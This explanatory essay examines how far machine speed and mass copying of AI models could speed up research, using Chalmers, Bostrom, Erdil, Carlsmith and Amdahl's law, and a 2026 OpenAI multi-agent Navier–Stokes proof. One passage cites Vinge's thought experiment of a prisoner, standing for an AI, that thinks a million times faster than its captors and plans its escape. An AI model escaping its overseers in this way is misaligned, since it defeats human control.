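In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it, there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

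The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always produces a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He grants that it may fail. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many machines are built.

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so running a machine faster does not make it more intelligent. In his argument, faster hardware is only a reason to think the later steps would come soon. He applies the same rule to brain emulation, which copies a brain's internal processes in software. Better emulation would not by itself produce AI+, though he thought emulated brains on fast hardware or in large clusters might create it much sooner than we could. By his definitions, then, premises 2 and 3 do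 not lead to a superintelligence, but they could still lead to a machine that meets the lower standard of finding answers its makers cannot find.

Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", an idea the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4, speed would pass every finite level within four years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers says, but he thinks speeds might still approach the physical limits.

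Serial speed has not kept up the steady doubling that the argument assumes. Processors reached about 3 GHz, or three billion clock cycles a second, in 2002, and the fastest have only about doubled since. Most of the growth in computing power has come from doing more operations at once.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His starting assumption is stronger than premise 1, because his model is already better than most of its makers before anyone copies it.

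### Neurons and transistors

Bostrom compares the components of brains and computers. In a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, he puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 Hz, or 200 firings a second, and the rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz. The ratio is

2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000.

If a mind ran faster by that ratio, it would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

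Bostrom's examples of fast minds use smaller numbers. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his description of a brain emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological brain and could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since five hours at that speed amount to 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. He exaggerates when he adds that such a mind would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter.

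Signals also travel faster in computers. *Superintelligence 5* lists a two-million-fold advantage in communication, because computer wiring carries signals at about 200 million metres a second and fast nerve fibres at about 100. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, adds that an AI could be the size of a warehouse, while a human head has to fit through the birth canal.

These two advantages limit each other, because a faster machine has less time to send signals between its parts. A nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide, and an electronic signal can travel 300 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought no faster than a brain could therefore be as large as a small country and still keep its parts in touch as closely as a brain does. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster could be at most 30 metres wide, the size of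 a warehouse, and one that thought ten million times faster could be at most three centimetres wide.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach 10,000 by a more cautious route than dividing one frequency by the other. They start with transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire at most 100 times a second. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, each waiting for the one before, to do the work of a single neural spike (one firing). The machine can then do the work of a million spikes in a row each second, so the ratio is

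1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

Bostrom's figures give the same answer, because both of his frequencies are twice as high. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes about 53 minutes.

The allowance of 1,000 is for steps in series. The number of transistors does not matter, because a circuit might use hundreds of them to represent how strongly one neuron is firing, and all of them could switch at once. Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 generous because it would mean that the strength of a spike changes 1,000 times along its route, with each change depending on the last and no shortcut through fixed circuitry.

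Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the work that a neuron does in deciding whether to fire. Nobody knows how many steps this would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in series. Adding a thousand steps would halve the speed ratio from 10,000 to 5,000, and adding 9,000 instead would cut it to 1,000. Their conclusion about what fast circuits could do is therefore fairly robust. It applies only once somebody knows what the circuits should compute, and they present it as an illustration of what physics permits.

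### From a clock cycle to a token

Today's AI systems do not run on circuits of that kind. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) explains why clock rate is a poor measure of how fast they think. Most language models run on graphics processors, which can do thousands of calculations at once. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but nothing useful finishes within one tick.

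Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. On the A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, this takes about 30 clock cycles from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. The basic operation of a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines a matrix (a table of numbers) of weights with the previous layer's outputs. Setting up and running one multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices are. Using the chip efficiently requires large matrices, which take about 100 microseconds to multiply.

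A typical large language model has about 100 layers, and each needs at least two multiplications in sequence. The model has to go through all 200 for each token in turn. Converting Erdil's figures into ticks of the A100's clock, which runs at 1.41 GHz, gives the following:

| Event | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Fetching from the nearest memory | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
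| Fetching from the next nearest | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Shortest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Matrix multiplication that uses the chip well | 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
| Whole pass through the model (one token) | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

A model that takes 20 milliseconds per forward pass can produce 50 tokens a second. A neuron firing at 200 Hz, the rate Bostrom uses, fires four times while the model produces one token. If a token is the machine's unit of thought, the ten-million-fold speed advantage Bostrom attributes to machines disappears.

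The figure of 50 is not a physical limit. If engineers divided each multiplication among enough chips to finish it in the minimum 4.5 microseconds, and the chips could exchange results instantly, a pass would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. The chips would be idle most of the time, so each token would cost far more.

In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on such hardware took this further and imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion weights, so that no multiplier has to be shared. He estimated that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain and need as much silicon as 310,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Erdil doubted that such a design would scale up, because a brain-sized version with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal at the speed of light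 could cross it only some 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that a designer would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, each keeping its own fast clock. That would solve the clock problem, but signals would still have to cross the distance between the chips.

Erdil describes the chips and models that companies use, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe the fastest hardware that physics allows, so they could accept nearly all of his account. His post does show that it is a mistake to infer an AI's speed from its chip's clock rate, as people often do.

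### A neuron's firing is not a thought either

Erdil's critics replied that his objection applies equally to brains. A single neuron firing accomplishes as little as a single clock cycle, and nobody recognises a face or completes a line of algebra in the five milliseconds between two firings. By his reasoning, neither clock cycles nor firings are the right unit, so comparing people with machines requires a task that both can do.

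A person takes about 300 milliseconds to react to a sight with a movement. The engineer in the discussion subtracted the time that signals spend travelling along nerves, which leaves a little under 200 milliseconds for the brain. If each neuron in a chain needs at least one millisecond to respond, the brain has time for fewer than 200 sequential steps. By Erdil's figures, a language model completes 200 sequential matrix multiplications in 20 milliseconds, which makes it about ten times faster per step. At Bostrom's 200 Hz or Yudkowsky and Soares's 100 Hz, each neural step takes five or ten milliseconds, and the model is 50 or 100 times faster. This calculation is very rough because a matrix multiplication and a neuron's response are different kinds of step, but it does compare steps that the model and the brain must each take in sequence.

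Another critic argued that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil answered that the size of the speed advantage varies widely. A computer multiplies two 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person does, while a language model writes perhaps 20 times faster than a quick typist. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more time to think to play as well as the best humans.

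He takes this as evidence of a trade-off between speed and quality. A model with fewer layers produces each token sooner but usually gives worse answers, and GPT-4 was both better and slower than GPT-3.5. Open problems need the best model available, which is rarely the fastest. Calculators' speed advantage over people in arithmetic is therefore almost no guide to how quickly a machine could work on the Riemann hypothesis.

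### Total computation and serial speed

Brains manage with slow components because so many of them work at once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to match a brain's performance. His unit is the FLOP/s, one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers per second. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

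- working out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail
- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, whose function computers can already approximate
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
- using the rate at which parts of the brain communicate, a method he discussed only briefly

Carlsmith gave most weight to the brain's mechanisms, and on that basis found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10% chance the task needs more than 10^21. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the right software might be very hard to create.

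If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and its neurons fire at most 200 times a second, it does about five trillion operations between one firing of a neuron and the next. A simple 2 GHz processor that does one operation per cycle runs through its cycles ten million times faster than a neuron fires, but does only 1/500,000 as much arithmetic as the whole brain. This is why Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be parallel as well as fast.

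The comparison depends heavily on which figure in Carlsmith's range is right. Erdil uses 10^15 FLOP/s for both the brain and the H100, so one chip equals one brain. If the brain's true figure were 10^13, the chip would equal 100 brains, and if it were 10^17, the chip would equal a hundredth of a brain. Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store the numbers and move them to the right place in time. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much, so his program regenerated the connections at every step.

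The same computing power can run many minds or run one mind faster. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, can do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is enough arithmetic for 400 minds at human speed or one mind at 400 times human speed. Across Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, the 400 could be anywhere from 4 to 40,000. According to AISafety.info, a computer with a million times the computing power per second can do the same computation in a millionth of the time.

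But running 400 minds at once is easier than running one mind 400 times faster. The 400 minds can run side by side and hardly need to communicate, whereas the single fast mind needs every step to finish 400 times sooner, and extra chips cannot reduce the time a signal takes to travel between them. Comparing total computation therefore gives a rough estimate of how many minds a computer could run, but only an upper limit on how fast one of them could think, and the real speed may be far lower.

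Erdil draws a different conclusion from the same figures. A language model's pass in 2024 took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so a brain has enough computing capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that present models do not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, although they are much better at parallel tasks. This conclusion is too strong, because no person can use their brain to run a language model, and Carlsmith says that 10^15 is not a measure of what the brain is uniquely "equivalent" to. If a model can summarise a contract correctly in a minute and a lawyer needs an hour, the model is faster at summarising contracts, however much computation the lawyer's brain performed.

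### Tokens, speech and reading

Amodei bases his range of 10 to 100 on comparisons like this. In a footnote, he writes that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. For a page of 500 words, that is a writing speed of 25 words, or about 33 tokens, a second. People read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so they would need about two minutes to read the page, about 60 times as long as the AI. A quick typist at 60 words a minute would need more than eight minutes to copy it, about 25 times as long as the AI would take to write it.

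At three-quarters of a word per token, Erdil's 50 tokens a second is 2,250 words a minute, about nine times as fast as most people read. He therefore understates the speed when he describes it as not too far from human reading speed.

Amodei repeated this range in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He had explained in the earlier essay that the figure had changed so little because larger models take longer to process each token and better chips shorten that time, and the two effects had roughly cancelled out up to 2024.

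Neither his figures nor Erdil's come from timing the leading models of 2026, and speeds vary with the model, the chips and the number of users sharing them. The table compares different speeds with human speech, assuming people speak 150 words a minute.

| Tokens a second | Words a minute | Compared with speech | Compared with fast typing | Compared with silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,125 | 8 times | 19 times | 5 times |
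| 50 | 2,250 | 15 times | 38 times | 9 times |
| 100 | 4,500 | 30 times | 75 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 | 45,000 | 300 times | 750 times | 188 times |

To write 10,000 times faster than people speak, a model would have to produce about 33,000 tokens a second, or one every 30 microseconds. By Erdil's figures, an A100 chip could not finish one efficient matrix multiplication in that time, and could do at most six of the shortest ones. A model that needs 200 multiplications in sequence for each token would therefore need different hardware or far fewer layers.

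Writing speed also overstates the advantage if the machine has to write more than a person would. A reasoning model's chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, including false starts. If a person needs H seconds for a problem and the model writes r tokens a second and needs n of them, the model is faster by a factor of

H × r / n.

Suppose a problem takes a mathematician an hour. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and needs 20,000 tokens to solve it finishes in under seven minutes, nine times as fast. If the model needs 180,000 tokens, it also takes an hour and has no speed advantage. Waiting for other software, such as a proof checker or a search engine, slows the model further.

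The time taken to complete a whole task includes all of this. METR found that the systems were several times faster on whole tasks, a much smaller lead than the ratios for writing alone. The whole-task figure is also more relevant to the argument, because a problem-solver needs the answer and not just the text. It excludes tasks that the systems fail, where there is no speed advantage to measure.

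A machine gains something from not having to rest. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a system that works five times as fast as a person and never stops does about 21 weeks of that employee's work in one week.

### What copies cost

Premise 3 has better support, because training a neural network takes vastly more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that took about 10^19 operations to train and needs about 10^10 to classify one picture. The computation used to train it could therefore classify about a billion pictures.

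The same reasoning gives a rough number of copies for a language model. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing does, because after each prediction the algorithm also has to work back through the network to adjust the weights. If a company trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, the same computers could therefore write about 3D/T tokens a second. Suppose that it trains on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then

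3 × 15,000,000,000,000 / 7,800,000 ≈ 5.8 million tokens a second,

which is enough for about 116,000 copies that write 50 tokens a second each. With 20 times as many chips, the company could run more than two million copies of the same model. Amodei's "millions of instances" refers to the clusters that he expected by about 2027, so his figure is plausible. In practice the number will be somewhat lower, because chips usually write less efficiently than they train, and because every copy needs memory for the text it is working on.

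The copies would also use little power. Erdil's figures imply that an H100 chip doing nothing but useful arithmetic could write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 to 200 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The chip draws 700 watts, so each copy would use between 3.5 and 35 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. Real systems are less efficient and newer models may be larger, but even at ten times the power, a copy would use 35 to 350 watts, less than an electric kettle. Raising and educating another human expert takes decades, and the new expert would not be an exact copy.

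Chips can serve many copies at once because the copies share the same weights. During each pass, the chip has to fetch every weight from memory, and can then use it for many separate requests. If the weights take up 400 gigabytes and a group of chips can read 20,000 gigabytes a second, reading them all takes 20 milliseconds, whether the chips are working on one problem or a hundred. Serving one user at a time would waste most of the hardware, so companies fill each pass with requests from many users. This makes a model cheaper to use when many copies run together and more expensive when one user wants a single copy to run as fast as possible.

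Current evidence supports a modest multiplier for speed and a very large one for copies. Models read and write roughly 10 to 100 times faster than people. When they can do a whole task, they finish it several times faster. A 10,000-fold speed advantage is a reasonable estimate of what specialised hardware might one day achieve, but no language model has come close to it. At ten times human speed, a year of thought takes about five weeks. A company running 116,000 copies could get 116,000 years of thought in those five weeks, but no single line of reasoning would contain more than a year of thought.

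## What extra speed and extra copies can and cannot buy

A hundred thousand years of thought may not be enough to solve a problem, because thinking for longer does not always improve the thinking. The best-known statement of this doubt is in Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. His "weak superhumanity" is the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, and Vinge thought the difference was profound, although he found it hard to say what such a mind would be like. The example of the dog's mind run at very high speed comes from this essay, in which he asked whether a thousand years of such a dog's experience would produce any human insight.

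In the same essay, Vinge described a case where speed would help. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors, and so has 114 years to plan for every hour they spend thinking. Vinge had little doubt that such a prisoner would find a way out. Unlike the dog, though, this prisoner starts out as clever as the captors.

The dog example is therefore weak evidence about a machine that starts at the level of a capable researcher. Human brains have changed very little in the last 5,000 years, yet people have gone from tally marks to quantum theory because many of them worked over a long time and wrote down what they found for others to build on. Dogs cannot record what they learn for other dogs. For minds that can, more thinking sometimes leads to better thinking, and how much it helps depends on the problem.

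### Work that cannot be divided

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits what extra processors can achieve. If that part is a share s of the work and N workers split the rest evenly, the job finishes faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and five of those days are work that must be done in sequence. If 95 copies share the other 95 days of work, they finish that part in one day and the whole project in six. A million copies would still need slightly more than five days, so the speedup can never reach 20-fold. The table shows how much the sequential share affects the speedup.

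| Share in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | just under 20 times | 20 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 909 times | 1,000 times |

These figures are optimistic because the formula leaves out the overhead of dividing the work. In practice the copies have to read one another's results, and some will repeat work that others have already done.

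Serial speed does not have this limit. If every copy also runs ten times faster, the five sequential days shrink to half a day and the maximum gain rises from 20 to 200. Speed and copies therefore work best together, and someone with thousands of copies may gain more by making them faster than by adding others.

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, in which the sequential part is a smaller share of the work. A company with 10,000 copies might finish one proof only 20 times faster, but it could work on hundreds of open problems at the same time.

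Workers can also sometimes avoid waiting for a sequential step by guessing its result. A mathematician who needs a lemma (an intermediate result) can assume it is true and see whether the theorem follows, while a colleague tries to prove it. If the lemma is false, they lose only the work that relied on it. Guessing does not help with the trillion rounds of scrambling, since nobody can guess the result of a round without doing the calculation.

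### When each extra element doubles the work

Some problems can be divided perfectly among workers and still be too large for them to solve. Suppose a safe has 50 switches and opens for only one combination of on and off. There are 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^15, so a machine that tests a million a second needs up to 36 years to try them all. A thousand such machines would need only 13 days. But each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so in about 36 years a thousand machines could open a safe with 60 switches, and a million machines could open one with 70.

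If each added element doubles the work, a G-fold gain allows log2 G more elements, or about ten for a thousand-fold gain. The same gain helps far more on problems whose difficulty grows more slowly. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousand-fold gain allows a problem about 32 times larger.

The technologist Ramez Naam has used this kind of growth to argue that AI will not improve itself without limit. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, quotes a version of his argument in which a team with an ability of 1 builds a machine with an ability of 2, and the difficulty of building a machine rises with the square of its ability. The new machine can do design work twice as fast as the team. Since the team's machine had a difficulty of 4, the next one can have a difficulty of 8, which means an ability of √8, or about 2.8. Its successor reaches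 about 3.4, and the series approaches a limit of 4. Naam concludes that runaway improvement on fixed hardware is impossible, which follows from his assumption about difficulty. But later machines in the series would still have nearly four times the ability of the human team.

Gwern replies that results about exponential difficulty rarely matter in practice, because they usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which people seldom need to do. His main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest route for a list of that size, because they could rule out nearly all the others without testing them. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was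 at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

People can also make a problem easier by changing it. A robot that navigates a warehouse badly will do better if somebody paints lines on the floor. In a contest, a machine only needs to do better than its opponent. Machines beat every human at chess and Go, even though perfect play in both is out of reach in the way Naam's argument describes.

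This reply is convincing where an approximate answer will do, but less so for theorems, because one false step invalidates a proof. It also fails for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst case, such as factoring the large numbers that protect encrypted messages. Gwern notes that spies usually get round encryption by stealing the key or tampering with the computer. That can let them read the message, but it doesn't help anyone factor a number whose factors nobody knows.

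Searching for a proof falls between the two. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a mathematician sees ten plausible moves at each one. That makes 10^20 possible paths, and a thousand-fold increase in copies would extend the search by only three steps. A mathematician with better judgement, who could narrow the ten moves to three without discarding the right one, would have about 3.5 billion paths to search. This reduces the work by a factor of nearly 30 billion, far more than any company could achieve by adding copies. On problems like this, Vinge was right to care more about the quality of a mind than its speed.

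### Waiting for the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected in 2008 to what he called "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading the scientific literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to run experiments, and those can't go faster than the cells grow.

The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of laboratory time, infinitely fast thinking would cut it to one year, a ten-fold gain. Thinking 100 times faster would already cut the nine years to 33 days, so any further speedup could save at most those 33 days.

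A better scientist may, however, shorten the laboratory time by needing fewer experiments or finding a way to run them side by side. Amodei accepts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments are slow, but still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, unless doctors agree on an earlier sign that predicts survival. Pure mathematics has no such delays, so speed and copies should help most there.

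### Repeated attempts

Copies are especially useful when a system rarely succeeds but a checker can recognise its successes. The chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance for each try. If a system solves a problem on 0.1% of its attempts, the chance is about 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries. A company that can run 3,000 copies of this system at once therefore has about a 95% chance of solving the problem in the time of a single attempt.

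If p, the chance of success on each try, is zero, more tries don't help. A trillion dogs, for example, could not prove that there is no largest prime. It is hard to know in advance whether a machine's p is zero or just very small, because either can produce a long run of failures. After 3,000 failed attempts, we can conclude only that p is probably below 0.1%. It could be 0.01%, in which case another 30,000 tries would very likely produce a success, or it could be zero.

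The attempts also have to be independent, but exact copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all the copies start from the same approach, and there is a 50% chance that this approach cannot work, then no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 50%. Giving copies different approaches reduces the problem, but fewer of them then work on the approach that turns out to be right.

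### What OpenAI proved in September 2026

The best-documented test of copies on an open problem is a run at OpenAI in the first week of September 2026. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to a fluid, and the second means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In 1934 the mathematician Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

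In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official problem statement lists four ways to win. Two are to prove that flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in a repeating pattern (B). The other two are to prove that a flow can break down in unlimited space (C) or in a repeating pattern (D), with a smooth outside force allowed.

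OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* takes routes C and D. For every positive viscosity, the proof constructs a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and that sets a still fluid moving. The fluid's top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays bounded.

It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and satisfies the equations, because one can put any flow into the left-hand side of the first equation and call the result the force. The hard part is choosing a flow for which that force stays smooth right up to the blow-up, even though the separate terms become infinite.

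OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming narrower and longer relative to its width. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and its speed grows in proportion to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. When τ has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its earlier value, the core is 100 times narrower and its fluid moves slightly more than 100 times faster. The core's energy still falls, because so little fluid is left in it.

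On its own, this flow would need an infinite force just outside the core. The proof adds rings of small, rapidly varying pulses, which take energy from the surrounding flow and carry momentum to where it is missing. These pulses cancel the infinite part of the force, and a series of further corrections makes the remaining force smooth.

### How the agents worked

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and considered it much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They then ran the new model on all the open ones and a few easier questions.

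The model ran as a system of agents. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run programs, read a stored version of the internet and send messages to others in its group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers suggested routes A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so some groups were trying to prove a claim while others were trying to disprove it.

One of the easier questions was whether solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found that they can, even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

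They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started on any of the problems. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

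The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, out of about 300 billion tokens for all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated on his blog that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

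### How much came from people

OpenAI's researchers did not know how to prove the result, but they influenced the search. They chose the problem, divided the routes among the groups, decided after the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, and had the groups share their ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

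Earlier mathematicians had also done much of the work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent several years constructing blowups using an outside force. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that their method adds successive small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction so that it dominates by the time the next one is added. By 2023 the pair had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the force it needed was too rough to satisfy Clay's conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on their work.

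So did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They worked for most of a year with publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-checked proof of a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Their progress had started the rumour. They released their results late on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own about 12 hours later.

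Buckmaster asked publicly whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it had learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether the drafts the two had kept in Codex had played a part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* gives both sides. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

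Accounts of the mathematics also differ. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, and that only its Euler proof is entirely different. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the approaches appeared different.

Even if none of the pair's drafts reached the model, the rumour was useful to OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not in fact solved Navier–Stokes, but the rumour suggested that AI could solve problems of this kind and that they were worth millions of dollars of computing. People in the field already thought that a solution was near. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and Martínez-Zoroa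 told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to solve it themselves. The proof is therefore good evidence that a machine can find an answer that its makers had not found, but poor evidence that people could not have found it.

### Independent checking

Mathematicians NPR contacted in September believed the proof was correct, mainly because it had passed the check in Lean, though they found its 166 pages very hard to read. On 11 September the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay will consider a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

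Other researchers have begun working on similar constructions. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) cites OpenAI's manuscript and is about using oscillating pulses to correct the leftover force. A second derivation along these lines would give mathematicians a reason, independent of OpenAI's text, to believe the result.

The proof left routes A and B open, because a blowup that needs an outside force does not show that a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* rightly calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. But one step depends on a file of numerical data that the paper's online repository describes as not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI,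 scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Nobody outside their team had checked the claim when that article appeared.

### How much thinking the run took

We can use OpenAI's figures to estimate how much of the machine's advantage came from speed and how much from copies. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This is an upper limit, because the group may not have had 10,000 agents from the start.

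If those agents wrote all 130 billion tokens, each of them averaged

130,000,000,000 / (880,000 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens a second.

People who think in words may do so at about the speed of speech. Assuming that speed is 150 words a minute, or 200 tokens, they think at 3.3 tokens a second. Each agent was about 12 times faster, but there were 10,000 agents, so their advantage over one person came mainly from how many there were.

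The factor of 12 assumes that the 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours and wrote all 130 billion tokens in OpenAI's figures. If the Euler work took the first 50 hours and the agents started only after that, they had 38 hours and each wrote about 95 tokens a second, nearly 30 times the speed of inner speech. If other groups wrote half of the tokens, the factor falls to six. In either case, copies contributed far more than speed.

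At the pace of inner speech, 130 billion tokens would take about 5,400 working years. Sixty mathematicians would have put in about the same if they had worked on nothing else since Leray's 1934 paper. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how much time people really spent on the problem, mathematicians do some of their thinking in pictures, and many of the agents must have repeated one another's work. But it suggests that the run did not fit vastly more thinking into its four days than a research community could do over several generations.

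Each agent wrote 13 million tokens on average, about half a working year of inner speech. A chain of reasoning could pass from one agent to another, but it had to fit into the same 88 hours. So unless some agents were much faster than average, no chain was longer than what one person could think through in six or seven months. By Amdahl's reasoning, the part of this problem that had to be done in sequence was small, at least for a system that began with decades of published mathematics.

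The agents also spent most of their time working alone. On average they wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. At 41 tokens a second, that is about one message every 20 minutes.

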